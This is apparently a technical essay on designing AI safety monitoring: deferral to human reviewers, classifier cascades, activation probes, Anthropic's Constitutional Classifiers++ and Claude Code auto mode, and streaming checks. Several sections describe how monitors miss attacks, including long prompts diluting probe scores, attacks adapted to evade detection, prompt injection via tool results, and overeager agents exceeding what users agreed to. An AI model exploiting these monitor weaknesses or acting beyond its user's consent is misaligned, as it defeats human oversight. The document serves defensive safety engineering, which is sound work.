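In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled them into a single average reader. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of the labels, the unaided reader on 91.9% and the assisted reader on 92.3%. Ordinary two-stage deferral, which chooses between the AI and the unaided reader, scored 92.0%, no better than using the AI alone. The researchers suspect that it overfit the small dataset.

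When the rule could also defer to the assisted reader, a simple correctness predictor reached 97.5% and the best version with a formal surrogate reached 94.4%. The predictor did equally well when its only input was which of 14 conditions was in question, and adding image features didn't improve it. This suggests that a safety team could start with a table of how often reviewers are right on each kind of output. But 97.5% is surprisingly high for a rule that chooses among three readers who each score about 92%, and the result needs repeating on more images. On two larger datasets, ordinary deferral did beat the AI and the readers, by 4 points and by about 1, though the researchers had simulated the AI's answers there.

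### Four outputs, two reviewers

If reviewers' workloads are unlimited, the best rule sends each deferred case to the reviewer most likely to get it right, so a reviewer who is better than the rest at everything gets all of them.

Say four escalated outputs are waiting, and Ana and Ben each have time for two. The table gives each reviewer's probability of deciding correctly.

| Output | Ana | Ben | Ana's lead |
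|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

Ana is more accurate than Ben on all four outputs. If the system gives her outputs in order until her time runs out, she reviews 1 and 2, Ben reviews 3 and 4, and they make 0.88 errors on average. The best joint assignment gives Ana 3 and 4 and Ben 1 and 2, which reduces the average to 0.46 errors. Ana then reviews the two outputs on which she is least accurate, because Ben would do much worse on them.

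A penalty between 0.06 and 0.20 for each output given to Ana instead of Ben would produce the same assignment, because her lead exceeds it only on outputs 3 and 4. The assignment also depends on how severe the errors are. If an error on output 2 were 10 times as bad as an error on any other output, her lead there would count as 0.6, and she should take outputs 2 and 3.

### Assigning a whole batch

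DeCCaF, the system that Alves and colleagues built at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, solves this problem for batches of cases. One model estimates the probability of fraud. A second uses the details of a case and an analyst's identity to estimate the probability that the analyst would decide the case correctly. It learns from ordinary records in which a single analyst handled each case, with more weight on mistakes that cost more. A constraint solver then picks the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions, given how many cases each person can take in that batch. Only this last step uses those limits, so a manager can change the roster without retraining anything.

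The experiments used a public dataset of a million synthetic bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A first model raised alerts, of which about 6% to 11% were real fraud, similar to the 8% of flagged outputs that are harmful in the invented service. Six scenarios combined two alert rates with three cost ratios. Each scenario had its own team of 9 synthetic analysts, whose chance of error depended on the details of the case. The classifier and the analysts each had to take roughly a tenth of the alerts.

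Alves and colleagues report an average cut of 8.4% in misclassification cost. Their results by scenario imply costs about 9% lower than with a rival learned method and 13% lower than with random assignment. The rival method trained a separate model for each analyst and gave each case to the best-scoring analyst with time left, as in the worse assignment of Ana and Ben. DeCCaF differed in both its training and its way of assigning cases, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from assigning cases jointly.

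DeCCaF did no better than random assignment in one scenario, where the alert rate was the lower of the two and a missed fraud counted about 88 times as much as a wrongful rejection. Of the ratios used, this one seems most like a safety check. At that ratio, the model of the analysts ranked their chances of being right less accurately than a random ordering would have, at both alert rates. DeCCaF still beat random assignment at the higher alert rate, perhaps because it chose well which cases to leave to the classifier. Real analysts' errors may be harder to predict than the synthetic analysts' errors, which follow a formula.

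Collecting the batch takes time, and the solver's answers kept improving for up to 60 seconds. This delay hardly matters for a bank account, but it could use up the whole deadline for an agent waiting to run a command.

### Setting workloads during training

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, build the workload limits into training instead. Their method repeatedly estimates which expert suits each training case and what labels the absent experts would have given, then updates the models to fit those estimates. Between these two steps, it adjusts the assignments so that each expert's average share of the work stays within bounds set by the designer. Once trained, the rule handles each case as it arrives, without needing a batch.

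They had first tried to control workloads with a price or a penalty, but this often failed. In one test, they wanted the classifier to decide 20% of cases. It decided none with a small penalty for missing the target and all of them with a large one, and searching between the two didn't find one that worked.

On a set of tissue images with two experts and half of each expert's labels removed, their method averaged 90.0% accuracy across all levels of coverage, compared with 88.1% for the best alternative. With no labels missing, all the methods become identical and score 89.5%, so a difference of half a point is probably noise.

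Splitting the work evenly lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 97.4% to 96.4%, on the same images with three experts and the classifier deciding about a quarter. The unrestricted rule had sent 46% of all images to the one expert who was 99% accurate, and the even split reduced that to 26%. On another image set, with eight annotators, an even split raised accuracy because the annotator who looked best in training wasn't the best afterwards.

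The shares are averages fixed at training, so they don't adjust when someone is off sick. The method also needs a separate model for each person, which becomes burdensome with a large team. A service whose staffing changes from shift to shift would do better with DeCCaF's approach if its deadlines allow for batches. Neither method models a decline in a reviewer's accuracy over a shift.

### The cost of reviewers' labels

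Standard training of a deferral rule for several experts requires every expert's answer on every example. If four reviewers each spend 2 minutes on each of 5,000 past outputs, that takes 667 hours. DeCCaF needs only one reviewer's decision per case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a method for choosing which answers to collect.

Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate deferral rules. For each example, whose true label is already known, it picks one expert at random and measures how much the candidates disagree about using that expert. It is more likely to ask for the expert's answer when the disagreement is greater. It weights each answer by the inverse of the probability of asking for it, which keeps the estimates unbiased. The algorithm then drops candidates that are clearly worse than the best one. If some candidate is nearly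 perfect, the number of questions grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples, whereas standard training asks every expert about every example.

In tests on ten public datasets, accuracy was about the same as with full querying. The algorithm requested around 35–40% of the experts' answers when there were two experts, and under 30% when there were more. Much of this reduction comes from querying at most one expert per example, which caps the share at half with two experts and at 4% with 26. Querying selectively cut requests by perhaps another quarter in the two-expert tests. The experts were simulated, each perfect on one class and guessing on the others, so their strengths were unusually easy to learn.

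The budget applies only while the rule is being trained. Once in use, the rule can defer whenever its costs favor deferral, so limiting how often it defers requires another measure, such as a higher *c*.

### When more reviewers make training worse

Adding an expert can worsen the deferral rule that training finds, even though the best possible rule would do no worse, since it could exclude the new expert. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, trained an image classifier jointly with simulated experts on different dog breeds. The system was wrong on 42.7% of images with 4 experts and 48.0% with 20, although each new expert had knowledge the others lacked.

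This happens because the surrogate divides its shares among all the labels, including a separate "defer" label for each reviewer. In the earlier example, with one reviewer who is right on 80% of cases, "harmful" and "harmless" had shares of 39% and 17%. With ten such reviewers, the surrogate divides by 9 instead of 1.8, so the two shares shrink to 7.8% and 3.3%. The gap between them falls from 22 points to 4, and the classifier has trouble learning which label is right.

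As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose counting only one expert per training example, the one the network currently scores highest among those who were right. The sum can then never exceed 2, however many experts there are. With 20 dog experts, the error was 41.3%. On real annotators' labels for the eight-annotator image set, going from two annotators to eight raised the standard method's error from 15.2% to 16.7% but lowered the new method's from 15.2% to 13.4%.

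A frozen model can't deteriorate this way, which is another reason to prefer two-stage training for a deployed system. A team that trains jointly should check the classifier's standalone accuracy each time it adds a reviewer.

### What a low average leaves open

These methods should reach a low average loss as data accumulate. How quickly they do so depends partly on how often reviewers are wrong, because learning where reviewers fail requires examples of their failures. One term in Mozannar and Sontag's error bound shrinks only as such examples build up. Reviewers at the invented service wrongly pass 0.8 harms an hour, so collecting 100 of these mistakes would take 125 hours, and someone would have to identify them as mistakes afterwards.

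A policy with a low average loss can still miss many harms. If neither the model nor the reviewers are good at spotting wrong medical advice, the policy with the lowest average loss may release nearly all of it and spend the review time on commands. The designer can cap the miss rate using the framework by Charusaie and Samadi, but the system may exceed the cap by a margin that roughly halves each time the tuning data quadruple, plus any error in the estimated probabilities. When harms are rare, few of the tuning data are harmful outputs, so the margin can stay wide for a long time.

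These losses also don't include time spent waiting for review. DeCCaF limits how many cases each person gets per batch, but a rule that meets its review budget only on average could escalate 150 outputs in one hour and 50 in the next. If reviewers can handle 100 an hour, 50 people or agents would still be waiting for an answer at the end of the first hour.

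## Chaining cheap and costly automatic checks

Reviewers at the invented service spend most of their time on harmless outputs. A stronger model could clear most of those before a person sees them. It is available at any hour, and the service can run many copies at once, though each call uses compute and adds some delay. The resulting chain of checks is a cascade, perhaps with a person at the end.

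### Costs and catch rates

Let *c*₁ be the cost of the first stage per output, *c*₂ the cost of the second, and *q* the escalation rate. Then

average cost per output = *c*₁ + *qc*₂

If the first stage costs a third as much as the second and escalates 10% of outputs, the average cost per output is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of a second-stage call. The first stage accounts for 77% of that because every output passes through it. Halving its price would save 38%, compared with about 12% from halving the escalation rate.

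The system could instead stop an output only if both stages flag it. If the first stage alone would catch 80% of harms and the second 90%, together they catch at most 80%. They reach that maximum only if the first stage also misses every harm that the second misses. They catch 70% if they never miss the same harm, and 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% if their errors are independent.

Harms that are hard for one model to detect are often hard for another, so the share of harmful examples that both stages flag may well be higher than the product of their separate detection rates. The second stage's benchmark score isn't enough to determine that share, so the designer has to run both stages on the same harmful examples and count how many both flag.

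The same bounds apply to false alarms, where they help because the system's false alarm rate is at most the lower of the two stages' rates. Adding a second stage that can overrule the first therefore cannot increase false alarms or reduce misses, as long as the first stage's threshold stays the same.

### Lowering the first threshold

The first stage should have a much lower threshold when it escalates outputs to a second stage than when it blocks them itself. Blocking on a false alarm stops a harmless output, whereas escalating it only adds one call to the second stage, which can clear it. A miss is final either way, because the second stage never sees an output that the first stage lets through.

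Suppose the hypothetical service lowers the fast check's threshold until it flags 1,000 outputs an hour, including an average of 9.5 of the 10 harmful ones. A stronger model then checks all 1,000 and flags 95% of the harmful ones and 8% of the harmless ones. About 88 outputs an hour reach the reviewers, 9 of them harmful. If reviewers still recognise 90% of the harmful outputs they read, the service misses 1.9 harmful outputs an hour instead of 2.8, and reviewers have 12 fewer outputs to read each hour.

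This requires 1,000 model calls an hour. The lower threshold flags 900 more outputs and catches 1.5 more harmful ones, so it is worthwhile only if catching one harmful output justifies 600 calls. The estimate is a little optimistic, because the newly flagged harms are likely to be subtler than the first 8, and both the model and the reviewers may recognise fewer of them.

### Reading the model's activations

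A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers called activations, one list per layer, which it uses to choose the next token. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm.

A probe adds almost no computation because it reads activations the model already computes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 numbers per layer, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

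A probe that runs while the model is still writing has to give a score after every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges open with the same harmless words and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead give more weight to tokens that the probe currently rates as harmful. This barely penalizes a low score early in a harmful exchange, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless one. They also average the scores of 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token can't stop a reply.

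Operation counts omit the work of passing activations to the probe and holding text back until the probe's score arrives. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured how much this work slowed a large model serving 64 simultaneous users with a probe of about 350,000 parameters. The model produced 4.8% less text per second when the probe shared its four processors, and 0.6% less when the probe ran on a separate fifth processor. Each probe also works only on the model it was trained on and needs access to that model's internals, which customers who rent a model through an online interface generally don't have.

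### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single *exchange classifier*, which judges each reply together with its prompt as the model writes the reply. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair.

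To reduce the cost, they built a two-stage cascade. The first stage was a smaller exchange classifier that cost about a third as much as the second. Its threshold was low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system). About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total cost. The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. A factor of 3 came from using a newer model in the second stage, so chaining the classifiers contributed a factor of about 2.

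The first stage used most of the compute, so the next step was to make it use almost none. In the final system, a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it. Average compute falls from 0.43 of a second-stage call to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction the team reports. The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first Constitutional Classifiers.

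The second stage doesn't simply replace the probe's verdict. The system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Zero means even odds, and a negative score means the exchange is probably harmless.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow, scoring production traffic without affecting users. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. If it had blocked everything the probe flagged, it would have refused about 110 times as many.

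The team paid outsiders to attack each version. The table counts high-risk finds, which are attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Compute, with previous version at 100 | High-risk finds | Finds per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
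| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then both scores | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clear, but the ranking by safety is uncertain. If the final system were as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would still produce at most one find about 48% of the time. At the previous version's rate, the probability would be about 12%. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. The rates exclude expert testers outside the bounty programme, who also broke the two-stage cascade.

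The last step didn't reduce refusals either. In the table, the final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two-stage cascade did. Anthropic's headline comparison is instead with the 0.38% refusal rate it reported for its first classifiers.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode mainly guards against an agent doing more than its user wanted. The design Anthropic described in March 2026 sorts actions into three tiers. The first is actions that can't change anything or that the user has specifically allowed. The second is edits inside the project, which the user can review later through version control. A classifier checks only the third tier, which is everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

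The tiers act as a first stage that uses no extra compute. As with any first stage, later checks never see the harmful actions it lets through. Many users had set up rules that allowed almost any command so that they wouldn't be asked for permission. Auto mode suspends those rules because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would skip the classifier.

The one-token filter and the reasoning stage use the same model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different final instructions. The system can reuse nearly all of the computation on their shared input, so the second stage adds little computation beyond the reasoning itself.

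The classifier's input consists of the user's messages and the agent's actions, without the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the tool results because they may contain planted instructions. Putting both back made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. Removing the user's messages too gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

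On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the filter alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and adding the reasoning stage cut it to 0.4%. As described earlier, the reasoning stage also raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are overeager, the reasoning stage prevents about 810 harmless actions from being blocked and lets through about one more harmful one. Using the filter alone would be better only if letting one harmful action through were worse than wrongly blocking about 780 harmless ones.

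Some harms are that serious, and it makes sense to treat them separately. By August 2026, Anthropic had added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve. It covers sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and administrators can add to it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reasoning stage had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. One user, for example, had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change) but hadn't agreed to it overwriting the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

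When the classifier denies an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry. After 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over, or the process ends if nobody is available. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of entirely harmless actions would reach 20 denials after about 5,000 actions, compared with about 235 with the filter alone.

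Retries also give a harmful plan several chances to get through. If an agent proposed three harmful actions, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would do so 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that has rejected one action is likely to reject a similar one. The person who takes over may not reliably catch harmful actions, since human approvers did far worse than auto mode in Anthropic's trial.

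Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the withheld attacks are better evidence, because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them.

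Anthropic also commissioned a test from another company, Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's latest models succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded without any safeguard, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent.

### Combining scores or overruling

In Claude Code, the reasoning stage makes the final decision on everything the filter flags, regardless of how confident the filter was. Anthropic's other system takes the probe's confidence into account by combining its score with the classifier's. Suppose the classifier gives two exchanges the same score of −2, which corresponds to a 12% chance of harm, while the probe gives the first exchange 3 (95%) and the second 1 (73%). If the classifier could overrule the probe, the system would release both. The combined scores are 0.75 (about 68%) and −0.35 (about 41%), so a system that refused anything above 50%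 would stop the first and release the second.

Averaging the two stages' scores works best when the stages make different mistakes, because a strong score from one can make up for a weak score from the other. If both stages must flag a harm, differences in what they miss lower the catch rate, as in the 70% case above. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and the separate classifier's rankings of attacks were less alike than those of two separate classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, averaging the probe with one classifier caught more than either alone, and more than averaging two classifiers. They chose the weights on the same exchanges, which slightly inflates the result, though equal weights did almost as well.

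McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared the two approaches more directly. They trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. At a false alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%. They then sent the cases the probe was least certain about to a language model. Averaging the two scores worked more consistently than replacing the probe's score with the model's.

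The average helped even when the language model was less accurate than the probe. One fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters did as well judging 40% of cases alongside the probe as it did judging every case alone, and McKenzie and colleagues put the typical saving in compute at two to three times. With the strongest model they tried, adding the probe saved compute but didn't improve on the model's best accuracy. They chose uncertain cases by taking those nearest the median score. Half the conversations in their tests were high-stakes, so the median was close to the dividing line. A safety team couldn't copy this rule, because when 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, the median output is plainly harmless.

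Letting the second stage overrule the first also assumes that the second is more accurate, but a good probe can outperform it. Alfano and colleagues trained a probe on more than a million labelled pieces of agent sessions, each a request, an action or an explanation. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given written instructions, caught 72.7%. If Kimi K3 could overrule the probe at that threshold, the cascade would catch at most 72.7%.

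The probe's lead depends on the test. It also flagged more of the harmless pieces, 10.8% against 7.2%. On whole sessions the two scored almost the same, at 94.1% and 92.6%, and on single requests the language models did better at low false alarm rates. A team should test which stage is better on its own traffic before relying on either for the final decision.

### Deferring only the uncertain middle

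In the cascades so far, the first stage can release an output but can't block one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade whose first stage can do both. A probe screens prompts for requests to help with cyberattacks. It clears prompts that score below one threshold, flags those that score above another, and sends only the ones in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdict is final. Chow's rule produces the same middle band, but sends it to a reviewer instead of a language model.

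The team at Google DeepMind judged each system by a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. Deferring about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone and, by the arithmetic above, costs about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. The team also reports beating Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which implies deferring about 2%. Past the best point, deferring more prompts increased the error, presumably because Flash's verdicts were then replacing the probe's on cases that the probe classified more accurately. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving in cost is better established than the gain in accuracy.

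Probes can fail badly on inputs unlike their training data. One common design, trained on short prompts, missed 88% of attacks in very long ones because it averaged over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage hardly affected the result. Training on long prompts solved this but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues found a less expensive solution. Their probe averaged over 10 tokens at a time and took the highest result, and it missed 3% of attacks.

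It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had adapted to avoid detection, compared with 21% for Flash. Flash never receives prompts that score below the lower threshold, so it can't catch the attacks among them. A team that expects determined attackers may therefore want a much lower threshold for clearing prompts than the one that minimises average error.

### What extra computation buys

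The costlier stage of a cascade often reads more of the session than the cheaper stage does, or reasons before it answers. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested the value of both on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, nearly all of them synthetic. They calculate a monitor's cost from the number of tokens it reads and writes and the price of each type, then plot detection against cost. Reading more gets expensive quickly. For example, a monitor that rereads the whole session after each of 100 equally long messages reads 5,050 messages in total.

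Reasoning step by step used many more tokens for little or no improvement. On one model, it multiplied the tokens written by 49 to 80 and raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.013 to 0.036. On another, it multiplied them by 38 to 113 and lowered the area by 0.004 to 0.024. This seems at odds with Claude Code, where the reasoning stage cut false alarms twentyfold. But that stage also has a less cautious instruction than the filter, so some of the improvement may come from moving along the curve, with fewer false alarms but more misses. Anthropic's published figures don't separate the two effects. A team could separate them by giving the one-token filter the less cautious instruction and remeasuring both its error rates.

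Changing the question put to the monitor helped far more than adding reasoning. In one set of transcripts, an agent comes across an instruction planted in an email or a web page, and a transcript is harmful if the agent obeys. A monitor that read the whole transcript and rated the intent behind it had an area under the ROC curve of 0.52, barely better than guessing. When the same model read the same text but rated the agent's current action, the area rose to 0.985. Both harmful and harmless transcripts contain the planted instruction, so only the agent's action distinguishes them.

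How small the first-stage model can be depends on the harm. In another set, where a user pursues a harmful goal through a series of innocent-looking requests, even a model with 2 billion parameters had an area of at least 0.90 when it read the whole session. On planted instructions, the area for monitors that rated actions fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion. Using the smallest model as the first stage would limit what the rest of the cascade could catch.

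Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor first raised a flag. In sessions with a series of requests, the monitor that rated actions could catch 94% of the harmful ones at a false alarm rate of 10%. Even with the threshold that gave the best timing, its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 43%. Nearly all the other flags came too early, often while the agent was still preparing. A monitor that ends the session at its first flag would interrupt work that might have stayed harmless. In a cascade, an early flag only triggers a call to the second stage, but the first stage has to keep checking if the second stage clears the session.

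Refusals also increase escalations. The researchers edited harmful sessions so that the agent refused at the point where it would have taken its first harmful step. On most models, monitors that rated actions flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions, always before the refusal. The researchers had set the thresholds using ordinary harmless sessions, at most 10% of which triggered a flag. A service whose agent receives many harmful requests and refuses most of them should expect a higher escalation rate than tests on ordinary traffic suggest.

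## Deciding what happens while the slow check runs

A second-stage model takes seconds to reach a verdict, and a person takes minutes. The system can hold the output until the verdict arrives, release it piece by piece and stop if the check flags it, or release all of it and review it afterwards.

Holding is the right choice for an irreversible bank transfer. No money leaves the account if the check recognises fraud, though the harmless transfers that the system escalates are delayed too. A chat answer usually appears as the model writes it, so a check that runs at the same time can cut off the rest of a harmful answer, but the user may have already read the beginning. An edit to a file under version control can take effect at once, because someone can easily restore the old version an hour later. Restoring the file doesn't fully undo the edit if the team has already shipped the new version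 to customers or if the edit published a password.

The earlier formula for the miss rate treats every harm as either stopped or released. With streaming or later review, the system may recognise a harm only after part of the damage has happened. If *u* is the average share of the damage that comes before the system steps in, then

share of damage prevented = *e*(1 − *d*)*r*(1 − *u*)

Holding outputs until they are reviewed makes *u* zero. In the invented service, if all harms are equally bad and no review is late, holding prevents 72% of the damage (0.8 × 0.9). If the service released everything immediately and half the damage happened before a reviewer stepped in, it would prevent 36%. An automatic check that caught only 60% of harms, but stopped them after 10% of the damage, would prevent 54%.

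### How long users wait

When the system holds outputs,

mean added delay = fast check's time + escalation rate × slow check's time

Suppose the fast check takes 0.05 seconds, the slow check is a model that takes 4 seconds, and the system escalates 5.5% of outputs, as Anthropic's probe does. The mean added delay is 0.27 seconds, but the actual delay is 0.05 seconds for 94.5% of outputs and 4.05 seconds for the rest.

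Companies often promise that a certain share of requests, such as 95%, will finish within a time limit. The 95th percentile here is 4.05 seconds because more than 5% of outputs go through the slow check. If the system escalated 4.9% instead, the 95th percentile would drop to 0.05 seconds, while the mean would barely change, from 0.27 to 0.25 seconds. Such a promise therefore also limits the escalation rate, even if there is enough review time to escalate more. The 95% promise holds exactly when the escalation rate, multiplied by the share of slow checks that exceed the time limit, stays below 5%. If a quarter of slow checks finished in time, the system could escalate up to 6.7% of outputs.

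The average delay is even less informative with human reviewers. The invented service escalates 1% of its outputs for 2 minutes of human review each, which adds an average of 1.2 seconds per output. But 99 outputs in 100 go out immediately, and one waits at least 2 minutes.

A percentile for single actions can mislead for agents, because a session contains many actions. If each of 50 actions has an independent 5.5% chance of escalation, 94% of sessions will trigger the slow check at least once. The total delay averages about 13 seconds per session, and a user who has left the agent to work alone may never notice it.

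In *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents as they run, Besanson (2026) advises against any check that calls another language model, partly because the extra call doubles the time each step takes. That is true if the check runs on every action. But if the agent's model and the slow check each take 20 seconds, escalating 5.5% of actions adds only 1.1 seconds to the average step.

### Stopping an answer partway

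A streaming check evaluates unfinished text. In *FreoStream*'s (2026) definition, the check classifies each new token as safe or unsafe, based on the user's request and everything the model has written so far, and ends the answer at the first unsafe token.

Like the probes described earlier, streaming checks are hard to train because most datasets label only whole answers. *Kelp* (2025) works around this by pushing the scores of the first few tokens towards harmless and those of the last few towards the label for the whole answer. It also penalises any drop in the score along the way, because once an answer contains something harmful, nothing the model adds later will undo it. The assumption that answers start out harmless is less safe, since it may delay the alert on an answer that is harmful from its first line.

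Other checks stop answers too soon. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares where three streaming checks stepped in with the first harmful token, as marked by annotators, in each of 300 answers. The paper's own check tended to stop close to the marked token, while Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B tended to stop earlier, before anything harmful had appeared. Stopping early did no damage with these answers, but a check that reacts to a suspicious opening will also cut off harmless answers that open the same way. *FreoStream* lists the blocking of sensitive but harmless text among the main weaknesses of existing streaming checks. The harmful part was also easy to locate in the 300 answers, so the comparison may not carry over to subtler cases.

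Smoothing reduces false stops but delays the real ones. Suppose a probe scores harmless tokens at −4 and harmful ones at 4, averages the last 16 scores, and stops the answer when the average exceeds 0. One odd token with a score of 20 raises the average only to −2.5, so the answer continues. But when the answer turns harmful, the average doesn't pass 0 until the ninth harmful token. Those nine tokens, about six or seven words, hardly matter in a long set of instructions, but they could be a whole password or a command that deletes a database.

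The remedy is to hold back the newest text briefly. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the system always withholds the last 16, the user reads about a third of a second behind the model and never sees those nine tokens. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) treats streaming as a series of irreversible release decisions. A monitor that recognises a forbidden pattern has still failed if it has already released the chunk that completed the pattern. The same text can arrive in chunks of different sizes, depending on the software in between, but the monitor should stop at the same place regardless.

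*SentGuard* (2026) applies this idea to sentences. It checks text in a waiting buffer while the model carries on writing, so most of the checking happens while the user would have been waiting anyway. On harmful answers, it stopped the model 64 to 451 tokens early on average, depending on the benchmark. This figure measures saved computation, but not how much harmful text had already left the buffer.

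### When a cyber-misuse probe raises its alerts

Alfano and colleagues reported unusually detailed timings for the probe they built for Reflection AI's model Beam. At each token, the probe compresses the 5,120 activations entering one layer of the model to 64 numbers and uses those to update a running memory of 128 numbers, from which it calculates a score. The memory carries over from earlier messages, so the probe doesn't have to reread them. In validation tests, this design worked best without smoothing, perhaps because the memory already evens out the effect of odd tokens.

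The labels used in training greatly affected timing. The researchers trained the same kind of probe twice, once with a label for each request, action or explanation and once with a single label for the whole session. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe trained on whole-session labels was slightly better at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones (0.958 against 0.947) but much worse at picking out the harmful requests within them (0.641 against 0.900). A team that chose its monitor by session-level accuracy would have picked the one that was worse at detecting when to step in.

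The test set contained 2,828 harmful sessions. The final probe's first alert came before the first harmful piece in 10% of them, during it in 56% and after it in 28%. The remaining 6% had no alert. The 94% detection rate reported earlier therefore includes the 28% of sessions in which the first harmful piece was over before the alert came. Some of these late alerts would still be useful, because the first harmful piece can be a user's request that the model has not yet acted on. Some of the early alerts may have been correct. When the researchers read flagged pieces that their labelling system had called harmless, many of those from harmful sessions looked harmful.

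In a second test, the researchers replayed the 1,282 attacks that had succeeded out of 15,507 that an automated attacker had already made on Beam. The probe flagged 1,171 of them before the answer began and another 24 while the model was answering. Acting only on the earlier alerts would cut the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.72%, and acting on the later ones too would cut it to 0.56%. Nearly all the benefit therefore came before the user could have read any of the answer. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, though, and one that adapted to it might succeed more often.

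What happens after an alert depends on the policy. *Kelp* assumes that the first harmful passage ends the answer permanently. Alfano and colleagues want the score to fall again if the model refuses, so that a long session can continue, but the score may not fall far enough. At the same thresholds, the probe flagged 21% of the harmless pieces in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% in sessions that were harmless throughout, although labelling errors explain some of the difference.

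The probe slowed responses more than it reduced throughput. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe on its own processor, the server produced only 0.6% less text per second. But each token had to be scored before release, and the median time to finish a response rose from 3.16 to 3.50 seconds, or 11%. With the probe on a shared processor, it rose to 3.72 seconds, and the median wait for the first token went from 288 to 385 milliseconds. A server can work on other users' text while one user's tokens are being scored, so throughput can stay high even when everyone waits longer. A team that has promised users a response time should therefore measure response time directly.

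### Reviewing after release

Besanson points out that a check run after an action can still prevent the next one. Later review is therefore most useful against harm that builds up over many steps.

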